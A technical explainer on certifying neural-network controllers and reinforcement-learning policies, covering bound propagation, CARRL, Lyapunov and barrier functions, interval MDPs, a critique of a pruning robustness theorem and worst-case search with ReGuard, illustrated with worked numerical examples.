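Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, h = max(0, 2x − 1), and gives these values for two actions:

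$$Q(\text{left}) = 3 + h, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 2.2 + x$$

The sensor reads x = 0.5 but may be off by up to 0.5, so the true x could be anywhere between 0 and 1. An engineer wants to know whether "left" is the better action for every such x.

Interval bound propagation carries this range through the network one operation at a time. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h lies between 0 and 1. The value of "left" is then between 3 and 4, and the value of "right" is between 2.2 and 3.2. These ranges overlap, so the method does not prove which action is better. It does not track that both values depend on the same x.

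Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formula by enclosing the neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

This gives x − 0.5 ≤ h ≤ x here, so the advantage of "left", 0.8 + h − x, is at least 0.3 for every allowed x.

| Method | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | Advantage of "left" |
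|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 3 to 4 | 2.2 to 3.2 | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| Linear bounds | 2.5 to 4 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Exact range | 3 to 4 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

The linear method's lower limit for "left" is 2.5, although the true minimum is 3. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 makes the bounds exact, because the neuron is off throughout one half and on throughout the other. Repeating such splits wherever the bounds are inconclusive is called branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the source of the formula for "left", describes a program that combines branch and bound with linear bounds and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

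Splitting can still take too long, because n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that finding the exact output range of a ReLU network is NP-complete. They use the faster linear bounds without splitting, because a robot has to choose its next action in real time.

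### Choosing the action with the best lower limit

The CARRL defence leaves a trained deep Q-network unchanged and alters only how it picks actions. The usual rule takes the action with the highest value at the observed state. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's value over all states the observation could have come from, then takes the action with the highest bound. In the example, the bound is 2.5 for "left" and 2.2 for the other action, so CARRL chooses "left".

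Everett and colleagues also give a certificate for each decision, which bounds how much value the chosen action loses compared with the best action at the unknown true state. The bound is the highest upper limit on any action's value minus the lower limit on the chosen action's value. Here it is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, although the chosen action is the best one everywhere and so loses nothing. Exact ranges would still give 4 − 3 = 1, because the certificate compares the value of "left" at x = 1 with its value at x = 0. Bounding the difference between the two actions' values, as in the last column of the table, avoids this comparison across states.

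Everett and colleagues report that CARRL recovered much of the performance lost to disturbed observations, both on a cart-pole and in simulated collision avoidance, where the policy picks one of 11 heading changes to avoid another agent. These results support the rule as a defence, but the certificate depends on their stated assumption that training has made the network converge to the optimal values.

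A policy's return depends on more than one decision. Suppose the network's values are within ε of the optimal ones everywhere, and the certificate shows a loss of at most η at every state the policy reaches. Each action then gives up at most η + 2ε of optimal value. Adding the discounted losses gives

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{\eta + 2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, a perfect critic and η = 1.5, the policy may lose up to 150. As in the earlier bounds, training doesn't measure ε. Even if ε were 0, the guarantee would cover only the simulator used in training, not a heavier robot or a faster plasma.

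For a guarantee to hold over a whole episode, the disturbance set must also contain every sensor error in that episode. For a sensor with Gaussian noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a range of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the readings in a 500-reading episode fall inside that range is practically zero. A range that contains all 500 with 95% probability needs about 3.9 standard deviations, and the wider range loosens every bound.

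A proof that an attack can't change the action doesn't depend on the critic being right. If such a proof holds at every frame, the attack has no effect on the episode. RADIAL-DQN had one for 99.4% of frames on RoadRunner. In an episode of 1,000 frames, that would leave about six where an attacker might still change the action. The proofs for the other 994 aren't enough to infer the score under attack, because one bad action can end a game.

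To bound the return without trusting the critic, an engineer can use the lower-bound test from the exact theory, with false readings added:

$$V(s) \le \min_{\hat s \in B(s)}\Big[ r(s,\pi(\hat s)) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,\pi(\hat s))} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s')\Big]$$

Here B(s) contains the readings the policy may receive in state s. V can be any bounded function, even a badly trained critic, as long as the inequality holds at every state. Output bounds can help check the inequality over whole boxes of states. The program then needs the plant's equations as well as the network's weights.

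### Functions that fall at every step

Control engineers check a similar inequality to prove stability. Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the controller acts. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step:

$$V(g(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region except the target}$$

A barrier function B proves safety instead. It is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and it satisfies

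$$B(x) \le 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; B(g(x)) \le 0$$

so the plant can never enter an unsafe state. In both cases the function may itself be a neural network.

The one-state linear plant, whose state grows 2.7-fold at every step without control, shows how this works for a nonlinear controller. Suppose a network with two ReLU units reproduces the equilibrium controller, u = 5.5x, but limits u to between −5.5 and 5.5, as a real power supply would:

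$$u = \max(0,\,5.5x+5.5) - \max(0,\,5.5x-5.5) - 5.5$$

The next state is 2.7x − 0.45u. Within 1 of the target, this equals 0.225x. For x above 1 it is 2.7x − 2.475, and for x below −1 it is 2.7x + 2.475. With V(x) = x², the inequality holds up to a distance of 1.456 and fails beyond that. From x = 1.6, for example, the next state is 1.845. Applying the Bounded Real Lemma to the gain near zero would not have revealed this failure. Retraining can't fix it, because the controller already applies the largest allowed action at 1.6.

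To allow for errors in the assumed dynamics, the program can treat the growth factor as another input with a range. If the factor may be up to 20% higher or lower, between 2.16 and 3.24, V still decreases everywhere within 1.1 of the target. The proof also covers a factor that changes from step to step, because the inequality holds at each step for every value in that range.

Barrier functions can cover outside pushes in the same way. With a growth factor of 2.7, the controller keeps the state within 1.4 of the target if no push moves it by more than 0.095 per step. If the state starts within 1 of the target, the controller keeps it there even when pushes are as large as 0.775. The smaller region tolerates pushes about eight times as large because the controller still has control effort to spare there.

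Neither function bounds the return directly. To give a bound, V has to fall at each step by at least that step's cost. In the example without pushes, V(x) = 7.7x² does this for a cost of x² per step up to a distance of 1.4, so the total cost is at most 7.7 times the square of the starting state.

### How much computing these proofs take

Li, Zhong and colleagues show how to check a neural Lyapunov function V for a two-dimensional system, over the square from −2 to 2 in each dimension. Their condition requires V to fall by 10% per step, with a tolerance of one millionth because the strict inequality can't hold at the target. If the state stays in the square, applying the inequality repeatedly shows that V falls to about 0.00001, but not that the state reaches the target exactly.

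The state may also leave the square even when V decreases. If V is x² + 100y², a step from (0, 1) to (9, 0) lowers V from 100 to 81 but ends far outside the region that the program checked. The guarantee therefore applies only to starting states where V is low enough that every state with an equal or lower V lies inside the square.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) reports that a method using hyperplanes to partition the region verified a neural Lyapunov function with 80 neurons in 1,519 seconds (about 25 minutes). The general-purpose program α,β-CROWN had neither proved nor disproved any of the function's properties after two hours. On a 50-neuron network for a bilinear oscillator, α,β-CROWN verified one condition completely within two hours and another on seven of eight partitions. The input format may explain part of the difference, because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, and each region had to be cut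 into several boxes to avoid the target point.

These networks are small compared with the EXL-50U controller, which has 1,024 neurons in four layers of 256. The state dimension also matters, because each ReLU unit in a first layer changes slope along a hyperplane. Eighty lines cut a plane into at most 3,241 pieces, but 80 hyperplanes can cut a six-dimensional space into about 326 million. A result in two dimensions is therefore weak evidence about six. The counts don't measure computing time, however, because a program can discard many pieces together.

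### Turning the controller back into a table

A third method returns to finite models. It needs a description of the plant and its noise, and proceeds in four steps.

1. Divide the region of interest into cells, and treat everything outside it as one lost state.
2. For each cell, bound the controller's actions and the average next state over all points in the cell.
3. Add the noise, and compute the lowest and highest probability of moving to each other cell.
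4. Find the lowest expected return that these probability intervals allow.

The result is an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of one number. An interval MDP reduces to an interval Markov chain when there are no control inputs to choose (*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, 2026). That applies here because the network has already fixed every action.

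This example again uses the two-unit network, with a growth factor of 2.7 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 added to each next state. The centre cell contains all states within 1 of the target, the edge cell contains those between 1 and 1.4 away, and the plant is lost beyond 1.4. From any state in the centre cell, linear bounds put the average next state between −0.225 and 0.225. Plain interval bounds, which treat x and u as unrelated, would give −5.175 to 5.175 and make the model useless.

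| From | To the centre | To the edge | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.932 to 0.955 | 0.040 to 0.058 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Edge | 0.271 to 0.932 | 0.058 to 0.311 | 0.010 to 0.425 |

Let each step before the loss earn a reward of 1, and let γ be 0.9. The lower-bound test now needs only one inequality per cell, using the worst probabilities in the table. The values 7 for the centre and 3.5 for the edge pass because their updates, 7.06 and 3.67, are larger. Robust value iteration raises them to 7.47 and 3.89. So the neural controller has an expected return of at least 7.47 from every state in the centre cell, as long as the plant and noise are as described.

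The best case within the same intervals is 9.55, so the controller's actual return from the centre is between the worst case and 9.55. Smaller cells would narrow this gap. Uncertain dynamics widen the intervals. If the growth factor can be as high as 3.24, the highest chance of losing the plant in one step from the centre rises from 1% to about 10%.

*Set-based Value Operators for Non-stationary and Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Adjé and colleagues, 2022) extends the contraction argument from the exact theory to parameters that change over time. This matters for cells even when the plant never changes, because the state can be at a different point in the cell on each visit, with different transition probabilities. Rectangularity, which was doubtful for an unknown constant such as the growth rate, fits this source of uncertainty well.

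If the noise distribution is unknown, an engineer can estimate the transition probability intervals from data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this with sampled trajectories, and its guarantee holds with high probability but not with certainty. With enough trajectories, each interval is either exactly zero or entirely above zero, so an engineer can tell which transitions are possible. The paper's alternative method, which uses a bound on how fast the dynamics change between nearby states, may leave intervals that include both zero and positive values.

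Much of this work constructs a new controller instead of checking an existing one. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), for example, looks for a policy that has at least a required probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. Certifying a finished network is easier in one respect, because the network already determines the action, but the program must then bound the network's output in every cell.

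The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which limits the method. Ten divisions per dimension give 100 cells in two dimensions, a million in six and a trillion in twelve. A million cells form up to a trillion pairs, each with its own interval, although most of these may be zero. The EXL-50U network receives only one number, but this doesn't help much because the next plasma position depends on the simulator's 386-dimensional state. An engineer could build a smaller plant model and add its error to the disturbance, but would then have to prove a bound on that error.

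| Method | Disturbances it can cover | What it trusts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds with CARRL | False readings within set limits | The critic's values, and through them the training simulator | Networks for cart-pole, collision avoidance and Atari, one observation at a time |
| Lyapunov and barrier functions | All states in a region, plus pushes and plant constants with stated ranges | The plant's equations, or a network that approximates them | Two state dimensions in the tutorial; 80 neurons in *Hyperlyve* |
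| Interval MDP | Random noise and uncertain dynamics, through wider intervals | The plant's equations and noise, or representative trajectories | A million cells for six dimensions at ten divisions each |

### A pruning theorem and its missing number

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, give a guarantee that avoids both cells and searches. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. They combine the bound of Zhang and colleagues on the damage from false observations with a limit on how fast the network's output can change:

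$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the size of the false change to the observation, α is the constant from the earlier bound, and c depends on how random the policy is. L̃ is the product of each layer's limit on how much it can stretch its input. Setting a weight to zero can't raise any of these limits, so it can't raise the bound.

That result about the bound is correct, but it doesn't support Pedley and colleagues' further conclusion that pruning "never makes the policy less robust". A network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0, so false readings have no effect on it. Pruning one output weight removes the second term and leaves max(0, x), which false readings can change. L̃ falls from 2 to 1.41, while the network's real sensitivity rises from 0 to 1.

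The paper gives no numerical value for the bound, but its settings for Hopper allow an estimate. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. The policy's standard deviation of 0.1 makes c about 4, and ε is 0.075. The bound is then about 5,900 times L̃ times the largest reward. No attack can lower the return by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.034. Pedley and colleagues initialise a middle layer with a scaled random orthogonal 256-by-256 matrix. Without the scaling, such a matrix doesn't stretch any input, but it contributes a factor of about 13 to L̃.

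Some of the theorem's conditions hold by construction, such as the feedforward network and the policy's fixed randomness. Others don't match the experiments. The proof limits the total length of a false change to the observation, while the experiments limit each coordinate separately. On Hopper, whose observations have 11 coordinates, a change allowed in the experiments can be 3.3 times as long as the proof allows. Training also continues between pruning steps and can enlarge the remaining weights, as Pedley and colleagues acknowledge. They offer a sharper bound based on the network's slope at each state, but pruning can increase that bound.

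Their experiments are more encouraging. At the best pruning level for each combination of task and method, pruning raised the average return under four attacks by 13% to 37% in 11 of 12 cases and lowered it by 10% in the other, on Walker2d. They chose each level using the same scores, which probably inflates the results a little. These results are reasons to try pruning, but the introduction describes the gains as certified robustness, which returns under attack don't establish.

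### A certificate of weakness

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) certifies how badly a controller can do. Its system, ReGuard, searches for network conditions in which a learned controller has high regret, meaning that it earns much less reward than some other policy would. Using regret instead of low reward keeps the search away from outages in which every controller fails.

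An outer program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a sequence of bandwidths, losses or job arrivals. ReGuard runs the controller and a few established heuristics on it and records the gap to the best heuristic. Let R(e) be the controller's true regret in scenario e, measured against the best policy in a reference class, and let ẽ be the scenario that the search returns. Their theorem is

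$$R(\tilde e) \;\ge\; \max_{e} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta$$

where ε is how far the search is from the best scenario it could have found, and δ is how far the heuristics are from the best reference policy in the true worst scenario.

If a heuristic beats the controller by 60% in a permitted scenario, the worst-case regret is at least 60%, apart from measurement noise, whatever the values of ε and δ. But the claim that the search has come close to the worst case depends on both numbers, and Hè and colleagues measure neither. In an appendix, they write that they don't claim a particular search algorithm always meets the condition on ε. For the video-streaming controller Pensieve, finding the best bitrate sequence for a whole session would mean comparing 6⁴⁸ (about 10³⁷) options, so they compare only short windows.

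The search found large weaknesses, with average losses of 64% for the congestion controller Sage and 43% for the load balancer Park. In the scenarios found for Park, it sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, though at least one fast server was idle in 98% of decisions. The gaps the search found were 1.6 to 7 times as large as those found by the strongest competing method.

Hè and colleagues then add simple rules that override the controller in risky states. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, the largest average gap the search found for Sage fell from 64% to 3.8%. The remaining worst case could be larger, because the theorem implies only that it is at most the regret of the returned scenario plus ε + δ. If ε + δ were 20 percentage points and the returned scenario had a regret of 3.8%, the worst case could still be almost 24%. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the simulators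 and network emulator used in the search, and covers only the conditions that the operator allows.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Some kinds of robust training can make verification much easier. In the RoadRunner tests, CAR-DQN had a proof for 76% of frames when its training loss used interval bounds, but for none when its training used gradient steps to search for attacks.

The neuron at the start of this section helps explain the difference. Its linear bounds are loose because it switches on within the allowed range. Everett and colleagues point out that the bounds are exact when every ReLU unit stays either on or off throughout that range. Training with a loss that contains the computed bounds favors networks whose bounds are tight, whereas training against individual attacks only favors networks that resist the attacks found. Li, Zhong and colleagues note that linear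 bound propagation is differentiable, so gradient steps can reduce the bounds directly.

They also describe training a controller and its Lyapunov function together. The program looks for states that violate the inequality, adds them to the training data, retrains both networks and checks again. *Hyperlyve* found such states throughout the region for one network and suggests retraining on them. The pair is certified only if it passes the final check, so errors during training can't produce a false certificate, though they can waste time.

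The RoadRunner comparison covers only tiny changes to pixels, so it doesn't show that training against pushes or altered masses makes a policy easier to certify. RARL's loss, for instance, includes neither output bounds nor a Lyapunov inequality, so a policy can do well against RARL's adversary and still have bounds too loose for a proof. An engineer who needs a certificate is more likely to get one by training the policy to satisfy the inequality that the verifier will check.
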